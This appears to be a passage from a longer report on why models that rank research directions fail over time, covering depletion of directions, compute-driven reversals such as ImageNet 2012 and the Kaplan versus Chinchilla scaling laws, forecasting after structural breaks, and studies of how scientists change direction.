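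Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported that AI had increased their productivity fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold increase, spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained, is only about 9% a point, although the effect per point appears to be growing. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* adds that the returns to AI agents' research will diminish as long as the agents cannot carry out the whole research process.

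r is the wrong number for a research judge to rely on, because very different rates of depletion can produce the same r. *GATE* uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, so its r is 1.25, close to the 1.39 implied by the averages that Chan and colleagues use. But if effort stays constant while the software doubles in quality, the growth rate falls by 20% with *GATE*'s value of β and by 50% with theirs. The historical data constrain r, the ratio of λ to β, better than they constrain either parameter, so they don't settle how quickly a fixed research team's payoffs should fall.

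### How depletion changes the ranking of directions

These estimates all cover whole industries or subfields, but a judge has to choose between research directions. The judge's ranking would still be correct if every direction's payoff fell by the same proportion, but it goes wrong when some directions run out faster than others.

In the funder example, suppose the success rate of method-tuning projects starts at 30% and falls by a fifth each year, while the rate for data-collection projects starts at 10% and falls by only a fiftieth each year. By year 7 the rates are 7.9% and 8.9%, so data collection has become the better choice. Suppose also that the judge has every past result, with equal numbers of both kinds of project and no label delay, and ranks the two kinds by their average success rate. The high early rates keep tuning in first place until the judge has 18 years of records. In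 year 18, with 17 years of records, it still recommends projects with a 0.7% chance of success over projects with a 7.1% chance.

This error is smaller if the judge gives more weight to recent results, but those results help only if someone is still trying the neglected direction. Bandit models with decaying rewards treat when to switch directions as a mathematical problem.

A direction can also lose value because researchers have succeeded in it, even if further progress is no harder. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute adds up. Suppose both use the same amount, so that halving either one's compute saves 25% of the total. Researchers then cut the second process's compute by a factor of 100. Halving it again now saves only 0.5% of the remaining total, while halving the first process's compute saves almost 50%. A judge trained on the earlier gains would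 send researchers to the second process even though the first now uses nearly all the remaining compute.

Much of this change is predictable from how far work in each direction has gone. In the record model, the success rate falls with time, but the nth attempt always has a 1/n chance of setting a record. If n is among the features x, then P(y|x) never changes and depletion is no longer a form of concept drift. A proposal's title and abstract usually don't include n, although a model trained on the literature may be able to estimate it. Training on the matched pairs that Tong and colleagues used also does little to teach a judge the effect of n across subfields.

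Researchers can judge how exhausted a direction is by counting past attempts only as long as those attempts draw on the same supply of results. When a new tool or a much larger computing budget brings new easy results within reach, a long history of attempts makes the direction look exhausted just as it becomes productive again.

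## How growing compute overturned the rules of machine learning research

As computing power and data grew, several rules about which machine learning projects were worth pursuing stopped working, even though past results had supported them. Some had been correct for the compute budgets at which researchers learned them. At least one rested on flawed experiments and was wrong from the start.

### Why hand-built features paid

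For most of the field's history, researchers with good judgment favoured projects to design better features. These features were numbers that a program computed from raw data using rules people wrote. In computer vision, the widely used SIFT features describe the directions in which brightness changes around selected points of an image. A simple trained classifier then used such numbers to choose a label. Speech researchers built knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract into their systems, and language researchers used parts of speech and grammatical structure.

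Designing features by hand helped because labelled data and compute were scarce. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. A classifier with a separate weight for each number can fit 1,000 labelled images in many different ways, most of which fail on new images. If a person first reduces each image to 100 informative numbers, the classifier needs only 100 weights, and the same 1,000 images are enough to set them much more reliably. Good features also reduce what the classifier has to learn. Moving a cat ten pixels to the left changes many pixel values but hardly changes the mix of edge directions in the picture, so a classifier that uses edge directions needs fewer photographs of cats in different positions.

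More recent experiments show the same trade-off. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared how closely vision models with different amounts of built-in structure matched brain recordings. Those with more structure did better when training data was limited, but their lead shrank as data increased. Matching brain recordings is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

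### The 2012 ImageNet result

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, asked teams to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a system's five guesses. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winners in 2010 and 2011 both used hand-built image descriptions and had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%.

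In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto trained a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features, directly on pixel color values. The network had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ran on graphics processors. Its error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up, which used hand-built features, had an error of 26.2%, and the other four teams ranged from 27.0% to 34.5%.

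The following year, the vast majority of entrants used deep convolutional networks, and the winning error fell to 11.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives later winning errors of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organizers then retired the classification contest.

A judge trained on the results of the first two ImageNet contests would have ranked a better hand-built feature above a neural network. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, so a proposal to train one could have looked much the same in 2012 as it did ten years earlier. Its likely payoff had changed because the available data and processors had changed. Hand-built features still performed about as well as before, since the 2012 runner-up roughly matched the 2011 winner, but they now ranked below neural networks.

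The Toronto team's result came not only from compute and data but also from dropout, a new technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This makes it harder for the network to memorize the training images.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that computer vision was one case of a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning, the two general methods that can use ever more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition,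 statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and phonemes.

Sutton attributes this to researchers planning as if compute were constant, although its cost falls exponentially and much more becomes available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project". Judging each project by its result at the end therefore misleads them, because built-in knowledge wins often enough to look worthwhile, while the methods that will win later look poor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) puts the growth in compute for pre-training, the main stage of training a language model on text, at fourfold a year. At that rate, the budget grows 64-fold during a three-year project.

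Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. According to Bailey's (2019) summary in *The Wrong Classroom*, Brooks objected that people had to make ingenious design choices before search and learning could succeed, so none of Sutton's examples is a case of computation alone. Convolution supports this objection, because people designed it around the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. But Sutton accepts convolution, and his claim is mainly about knowledge of how to solve a particular problem. The objection therefore narrows the lesson to a claim about which kinds of human knowledge keep their value.

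Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson* quotes Bailey's own objection, which is about measurement. She accepts that the benchmark matches the real goal in vision and speech recognition, but not when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence". DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning and asks which problems it can solve and which it can't.

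The lesson is also a weak guide to timing when choosing projects. Sutton selected his cases after the winners were known, and he gives no way to tell when a general method will overtake a specialized one. A funder who backed convolutional networks in 1990 was right but had to wait more than 20 years for the ImageNet result.

### How to divide a larger budget

Even if scale matters, a developer with a fixed training budget must choose between training a large model on less text and a small model on more. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The aim is the lowest loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

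In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for training compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Three methods of analysis gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, so model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases.

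For 100 times the compute, the two rules give:

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times | 100^0.5 = 10 times |
| Training text | 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times | 100^0.5 = 10 times |
| Text per parameter | falls by a factor of about 8 | unchanged |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a large range of tasks.

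Developers had favored model size over training text even more than the first rule advised. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters, 530 billion, but trained on slightly less text, 270 billion tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it should have had about 1.5 times as much text as GPT-3.

### Why the first rule was wrong

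Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for every model, however much text the model would see. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the original method and got an exponent near 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed in each step). They then corrected one feature of the method at a time.

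| Experiment | Exponent, first dataset | Exponent, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the amount of text | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected made little difference. The other three flaws distorted the results for small models most. The compute count omitted the final layer, which accounted for about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The warmup, during which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed more text than was otherwise optimal just to complete it. Every model also used the same large batch size,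 so small models took only a few hundred training steps.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) put more weight on how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The original count left out embeddings, the parameters that represent each word fragment as a list of numbers. By Pearce and Song's fitted formula, a model with N other parameters has about 47,491 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. Embeddings are therefore 83% of the total when N is one million, but 4.5% when N is one billion. Leaving them out understates the size of small models far more than that of large ones, which exaggerates how fast model size should grow with compute. When Pearce and Song simulated models of the original sizes using the loss formula from the Chinchilla study and left out the embeddings, they obtained growth exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

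The two explanations overlap, and both trace the error to measurements on small models. Checking the fit would not have revealed the error, because a rule can fit the measured range almost perfectly and still be wrong beyond it. On the first dataset, the line through the reproduced results had an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit, while the line through the fully corrected results had an R² of at least 0.994 at every stage Porian and colleagues tested.

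Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail at some point. With enough compute, their formula for compute-optimal training predicted a lower loss than their formula for limited data allowed. The two formulas crossed at about 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 operations, with an uncertainty of about tenfold either way. Kaplan and colleagues described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher's developers used 5.8 × 10^23 operations about two years later.

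The newer rule is also unsettled. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that high-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that restores part of Kaplan and colleagues' formula. At the largest current compute budgets, the ratio it recommends differs from the Chinchilla formula's by a factor of 100. The evidence is therefore better for growing parameters and tokens at roughly the same rate than for any exact ratio between them.

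### How a ranking reverses as budgets grow

Hand-built features lost to learned ones because the two improved at different rates. The same can happen with any two methods. Suppose method A has an error of 40 × C^(−0.1) percent and method B an error of 80 × C^(−0.2) percent, where C is the compute budget in arbitrary units.

| Budget | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 31.8% |
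| 1,024 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,048,576 | 10% | 5% |

A judge whose records stop at 100 units has seen A win every comparison, so it will recommend A at a budget of a million units, where A's error is twice B's.

The judge would do better if it were trained to predict each method's rate of improvement instead of the winner. The gap between the methods narrows from 40 points to less than 7 within the first 100 units, and lines through the two sets of results cross at 1,024 units. But a small error can move the crossing point a long way. If a researcher estimates B's exponent as 0.17 instead of 0.20, the predicted crossing moves to about 20,000 units. The revision of the first scaling rule shows that errors in measured exponents can be much larger than 0.03.

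In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten neural network designs. They found that the designs improved at different rates with scale, and that the best design could differ from one scale to another.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for a given performance. In the example, B's gain over A is C/1,024, which is less than 1 at budgets below 1,024 and reaches 1,024 at a budget of about a million. A figure for the gain is therefore meaningless without the budget at which it applies.

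*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

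They found much larger gains when they varied the scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. From their fitted curves, they estimated a gain of about 77 times for the budgets of 2017. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, which may explain the gain.

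Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical large compute budget of 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the change from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 to the change from the first scaling rule to the second, and 2.6 to all the improvements that help equally at every scale. These factors multiply to about 3,360. The first two, whose benefits depend on compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

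The general finding is more secure than these figures. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves to roughly 100,000 times more compute, the kind of extrapolation that misled earlier researchers. Better settings for large LSTMs could also shrink the gap. The earlier study found no sign that exponents had changed much, but it relied on published results for many different models rather than controlled comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless treat it as settled that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. They add that if this continues, automated research could produce much better algorithms but still have to wait for enough training compute to benefit from them.

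Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design, mixture of experts. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A research judge trained to predict the first measure would credit each new model with progress that came from more compute.

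Research agents that screen ideas in small experiments are especially vulnerable to this problem. They would keep improvements that help a little at every scale but could reject the next equivalent of the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. Small experiments at a single compute budget would not identify such methods, however many were run.

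### Scarce text and expensive answers

The rule that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion assumes that developers can get more text. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows only 3% a year, while compute grows fourfold. After five years at those rates, compute would have grown about 1,000-fold and developers following the rule would need 32 times as much text, but the web would contain only 1.16 times as much.

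A small-scale study limited training to 200 million tokens but allowed unlimited compute. The standard remedies were to repeat the text and enlarge the model, but both eventually caused overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that do not help with new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models did better again with much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

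Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The estimated lowest loss was 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size and 3.34 for an unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters each. Here, too, the ranking depended on scale, because the best training settings for one model were not the best for a large group. Together, all the changes matched the standard method's best result with 5.17 times less text.

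These are older practices that abundant text had made less useful. The 2012 ImageNet winner used dropout to limit overfitting, and the 2013 winner averaged several networks. Gundlach and colleagues got better results from LSTMs trained on large amounts of web text when they turned dropout off, as Transformer developers commonly do. Limited text makes such safeguards valuable again. It also favours large models trained on relatively little text, much as Kaplan and colleagues advised, though for a different reason. Results from 200 million tokens may not hold at the scale of Chinchilla, which was trained on 7,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that they will, but this is another extrapolation.

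The compute needed for inference, which means running a model after training, favors smaller models instead. For a model with N parameters, processing a token takes roughly 6N operations in training and 2N in use, so inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train smaller models on more text. Kim and colleagues describe models with 2,000 training tokens per parameter, 100 times the ratio of 20 that they give for the Chinchilla rule. Such a model has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text of one that follows the rule with the same training compute. One compromise is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger model or a group of models. In one case, a single small model kept 83% of the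 benefit of averaging eight.

Reasoning models use even more compute at inference because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. They must now divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and neither of the older scaling rules covers that choice.

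### Which rules failed and which had a limited range

Repeating a comparison at the original budget can show whether a rule was wrong from the start or stopped holding as budgets grew. Porian and colleagues in effect did this for the first scaling rule. Their models had between 5 million and 901 million parameters, well within the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and an exponent of about 0.5 was correct there too once the small models were properly trained. The rule was already wrong at the original scale, and growing budgets only made the error waste enough compute for researchers to notice.

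Hand-built features and safeguards against overfitting worked when data was scarce, and experiments with limited text suggest that the safeguards still help when it is. The rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter also has a limited range, because it assumes plentiful new text and ignores the compute needed to run the trained model.

A developer training a research judge on old results should treat these cases differently. If a rule held only within a limited range, the old labels are still accurate, and the judge can use them as long as each record includes the compute and data available at the time. That information does not help if the experiments were flawed, so someone has to correct the results or rerun the experiments.

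Recording the compute budget does not help with budgets larger than any in the records. In 2011 the contest's results included no large neural network trained on a million images, so no weighting of those results could have shown what one would achieve. But discarding old records once budgets grow removes evidence that may become useful again. A judge trained only on results from the years of abundant web text would have been unlikely to recommend averaging models or strong weight decay, just when growing compute and limited text made both worth trying again.

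## Why a fitted judgment keeps failing after a sudden break

After a sudden change, a judge can repeat the same error for years even as outcomes keep contradicting it. Economists see this problem in forecasts of growth and inflation, and Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle have developed a theory of why such forecasts fail after a break and which ones recover. They wrote it for economic time series, so it applies to research only by analogy, and it fits parts of research badly.

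### Why a change in the mean does the most harm

In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) define forecast failure as a significant fall in accuracy compared with what the forecaster expected. By this definition, a model that has always missed by two points has not failed if it still misses by two points. They argue that the main cause of failure is a location shift, a change in the long-run mean of a series.

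In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) divide forecast errors into seven sources and ask which of them average out to zero. If a project's payoff depends on the team's experience but the judge has no information about that experience, it scores experienced teams too low and others too high. These errors cancel on average and were already present in the past records, so the judge does as well as its developers expected. Random noise and imprecise estimates also mainly widen the spread of errors. Castle and colleagues show that forecasts stay right on average even if the effect of every feature changes, provided the mean outcome does not. A wrong value for the mean pushes the errors in the same direction every time, so they do not cancel.

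A variable missing from the model becomes harmful when its average shifts and changes the mean payoff. A judge that ignored compute budgets would have lost little accuracy while budgets were stable. Clements and Hendry add that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as the world, because there is no break for a model that already includes a term for the change.

### The error that does not fade

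Let x(t) be the average payoff of one research direction in year t, and suppose that

x(t) = μ + ρ(x(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

Here μ is the long-run mean, and ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) is the share of last year's deviation from the mean that carries over. The noise ε(t) has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the fitted model has the true values of μ and ρ, so its forecast is μ + ρ(x(t−1) − μ).

Now the mean moves to μ*. Payoffs follow the same equation with μ* in place of μ, but the forecast still uses μ. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

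error = (1 − ρ)(μ* − μ) + ε(t)

The first term does not depend on t, so the average error is the same in every later year. The model uses each new outcome only to measure how far the payoff is from the old mean, and then predicts a partial return to that mean, which never happens. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, show this in successive forecasts of US output around the 2008 recession. The forecasts repeatedly predicted a return towards the old path, so on a chart they stick out from the actual figures like a hedgehog's spines.

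A much cruder forecast repeats the last value, x(t−1). Suppose the mean benchmark gain in a direction drops from 10 points to 4, and ρ is 0.5. Without noise, the two forecasts perform as follows.

| Year after the break | Payoff | Fitted forecast | Error | Last value repeated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | −3 | 10 | −3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8.5 | −3 | 7 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 7.75 | −3 | 5.5 | −0.75 |
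| 4 | 4.375 | 7.375 | −3 | 4.75 | −0.375 |

Neither forecast anticipates the break, so both miss by the same amount in the first year. After that, the crude forecast's average error shrinks by a factor of ρ each year.

The drawback of repeating the last value is noise. If ρ is 0, its error contains this year's noise and last year's, so once the break has passed its mean squared error is 2σ². The fitted model's is σ² + (μ* − μ)². Repeating the last value is therefore better when

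2σ² < σ² + (μ* − μ)², or |μ* − μ| > σ

The crude rule is more accurate once the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 2 points, a shift of 6 points gives mean squared errors of 40 for the fitted model and 8 for the crude rule. A shift of 1 point gives 5 and 8, so the fitted model is better. For other values of ρ, the threshold is σ/√(1 − ρ²), which is the standard deviation of the payoff itself.

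The derivation assumes that nobody refits the model. Refitting it to all the records reduces the error only slowly. If ρ is 0, then with 20 years of records from before the break and 5 from after it, the estimated mean still has 80% of the original error.

A research judge can therefore explain past results well and still predict less accurately than a rule that copies recent hits. For example, the funder's method-tuning projects used to succeed 30% of the time and now succeed 10% of the time. In a batch of 20 such projects, chance alone moves the success rate by about 6.7 percentage points, so a fall of 20 points is well above the threshold. The old prediction of 30% now has a typical error of about 21 points, compared with about 9.5 points for repeating the last batch's rate.

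### Two repairs that keep what the model has learned

Forecasters do not have to throw the fitted model away. In an intercept correction, they add its latest error to its next forecast. In the model above, the corrected forecast for year t+1 is

μ + ρ(x(t) − μ) + [x(t) − μ − ρ(x(t−1) − μ)] = x(t) + ρ(x(t) − x(t−1))

The old mean μ cancels. In the numerical example, the corrected forecast for the second year is 7 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 5.5, which is right on average.

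Differencing means forecasting the change in a series instead of its level. Here the forecast change is ρ times the last change, which gives the same formula. Castle and colleagues show that the two repairs are also equivalent in their more general model. Both repairs double the variance of the noise. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that several versions of differencing reduce a model to a naive rule that is often hard to beat.

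Castle and colleagues tested these methods on annual growth in UK output. They fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011, which covers the recession. The table gives errors in percentage points, and a negative average means growth was lower than forecast.

| Forecast | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Model of past growth | −1.13 | 1.65 |
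| The same with an intercept correction | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Model of growth, inflation and interest rates | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| The same after differencing | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Last value repeated | −0.11 | 1.61 |

The uncorrected models fitted the earlier data best. A version of the three-variable model that also allowed for past shifts and outliers gave the least accurate forecasts, with a root mean square error of 2.62. Repeating the last value removed most of the average error, but added enough noise to cancel nearly all of the benefit. The corrected models did better because they kept the learned relations and dropped only the outdated mean.

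When there is no location shift, the repairs make forecasts worse. Castle and colleagues also forecast UK unemployment for 2009 to 2014, when it rose much less than the fall in output suggested. Their best model had a root mean square error of 0.79 points, and differencing raised it to 1.13. This comparison covers only six forecasts. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, methods that adapt quickly were more accurate.

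Correcting for past errors can also fail after another kind of break, in which each value starts to depend less on the one before. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated series with such a break at the midpoint. Over the whole sample, correction cut the mean squared error by about a quarter. After the break, however, a fixed correction raised the error by 11% and one estimated from past data raised it by 21%, because past errors no longer predicted the next one well enough.

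Castle and Hendry suggest averaging several recent values to reduce noise. If ρ is 0, the mean of the last four outcomes has a mean squared error of 1.25σ², compared with 2σ² for the latest outcome alone, but this requires four outcomes from after the break. They also found in simulations that averaging the forecasts of a fitted model, a quickly adapting rule and a simple autoregression often came close to the lowest error. But in the UK output test, the average of all the forecasts did worse than several of the repaired models.

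### What the repairs would mean for a research judge

A funder would apply an intercept correction by tracking the judge's recent errors and adjusting later scores to offset them. If the judge predicted a 30% success rate for tuning projects and only 10% of the latest batch succeeded, the funder would subtract 20 percentage points from the judge's next tuning scores. The judge's ranking of tuning projects would stay the same.

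Each direction needs its own correction, because subtracting 20 points from every score would not change any choices. Each correction also needs results from its own direction. The funder in the example pays only for tuning projects, so the correction lowers its tuning score to 10%, while its recorded rate for data collection stays at 10%. The two directions are then tied, and only new data-collection projects could provide the results to break the tie.

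Gong and colleagues' older judge of management research overrated recent pitches. For this judge, an intercept correction would mean a stricter cutoff for the top journal tier.

Differencing would use the judge only to predict the effect of a change. Suppose it has learned that doubling the training data adds three points to a benchmark gain. To assess a proposal with twice the data, a funder would add three points to the latest result in that research direction and ignore the older average. This works if the break changed the general level of payoffs but not the effect of extra data. It would often have failed after the reversals that came with larger compute budgets, because the methods' relative merits had changed too.

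### Where research differs from an economic series

Research produces few results to learn from. With 20 finished projects a year, a fall in the success rate from 30% to 10% is easy to distinguish from noise. With only two, chance typically moves the yearly rate by about 21 points, so predicting that last year's rate will repeat does slightly worse than keeping the outdated prediction of 30%, which is off by 20 points. Payoffs such as citations are also extremely uneven, so a single very successful paper could distort a rule that copies recent results.

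Label delay further weakens the crude rule of copying the latest known hits. If outcomes take two years to arrive and a new break comes every two years, a funder who follows this rule is always copying hits from before the most recent break.

The latest labels may also be wrong. Castle and colleagues point out that an inaccurate latest value has the same effect on a forecast as a location shift. A forecaster cannot tell a break from a measurement error after one surprising observation, and the two require opposite corrections. A new paper with few citations may belong to a declining research direction, or readers may not have found it yet.

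A larger difference is that a funder has to choose between projects, while a forecaster usually needs only the level of a series. When the two success rates in the funder example swap, each direction has a location shift, but the average over all proposals does not. Clements and Hendry similarly say that changes in how strongly one variable affects another may hardly reduce forecast accuracy, but can seriously distort policies based on those effects. Choosing research is closer to setting policy. Their case that shifts in the mean matter most is therefore weaker for a judge that ranks projects, since it could predict the average payoff perfectly and still choose the wrong projects.

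Clements and Hendry also concede that a rule based on the last value follows outcomes after the event rather than really forecasting them. Such a rule cannot recommend a direction that has no recent successes. Someone who copied the previous year's winning ImageNet entries would have chosen hand-built features in 2012 and neural networks in 2013. The delay was only a year because the contest was annual and scored everyone at once. Most fields have no similar contest for testing a new direction.

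### How scientists fare when directions change

A judge's failures after a break matter only relative to people's failures. Two studies of human researchers are relevant to this comparison, though neither measures judgment directly.

Hill and colleagues reported a "pivot penalty" in *Nature* in 2025. They found that researchers' new work had less impact the further it departed from their earlier work. If moving itself causes this decline, a scientist who correctly sees that a direction is no longer productive may still do worse than usual after leaving it. The penalty may therefore reflect a lack of skill in the new area more than a poor choice of problem.

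The penalty also does not show that moving was a mistake, because someone who left a failing direction might have achieved even less by staying. Researchers whose work is going badly may also be more likely to move, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the pattern. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and thought that the study had explored the benefits of pivoting too little.

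Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a subfield after a leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as senior author in the five years before their death, an algorithm gathered articles on similar topics to form a small subfield, producing 3,076 subfields in total. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on features such as the journal and year of the original paper and the scientist's age. They estimated the effect of a death as the change in a subfield's output afterwards, relative to the change in the matched subfields over the same period.

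After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Five years later, the rise was large enough to offset the fall. Non-collaborators' extra papers were concentrated among the most cited. From the study's estimates, their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38% and those between the 75th and 95th percentiles by about 13%, while those in the bottom quarter did not clearly change. The growth came from papers on the subfield's central topics that cited none of its earlier literature, and most of the new authors came from other fields. The main results also hold for sudden deaths, which the scientists could not have prepared for.

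These deaths removed people whose presence had influenced what others tried, but did not change which experiments would work. The results therefore suggest that some valuable directions had been open earlier and that outsiders had left them alone. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a prominent figure, and found little sign that the leading scientists had used their control over grants or journals to keep others out. This is evidence that a scientific community can be slow to change direction, but not that the scientists who died had judged those directions badly.

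Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than newcomers, so the evidence on individuals is less one-sided than the study's title suggests. They also warn against applying their own results to fields organized very differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where teams are very large.

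The remaining case for human judgment is that people may see a break coming. Castle and colleagues think forecasters can sometimes do this if they add information about what drives breaks, such as new laws or wars, to the usual data. The break has to be predictable, the information has to be available in time, and the forecasting model must already use it. In 2011, a vision researcher who knew how fast graphics processors were improving had relevant information that was missing from the contest results, although a judge built on a general language model might have been trained on text about the same processors. Even advance information may not help much. Castle and colleagues report that modelling a location shift while it is under way has worked little better than the simple repairs, because the forecaster must first assume the shape of the change.

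## How the definition of success changes

The forecasting repairs assume that people measure payoffs in the same way before and after a break. But a judge can predict a project's result correctly and still be wrong about its success if the definition of success has changed. If a project's full outcome z must reach a score b on the measure m, the label is

y = 1 if m(z) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

The bar b can rise while the measure stays the same. An unchanged measure can also stop separating good systems from better ones. Or people can discover that the measure was faulty and repair or replace it.

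### A rising bar

About five years ago, OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the model scored 55% on a test where children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. OpenAI's chief research officer remembers jumping up and down over "things that we would laugh at now". By 2023 the company's best model passed the same test easily. A judge that predicted a score of 55% for a new project in 2023 could have been right, but nobody would have called that score a success.

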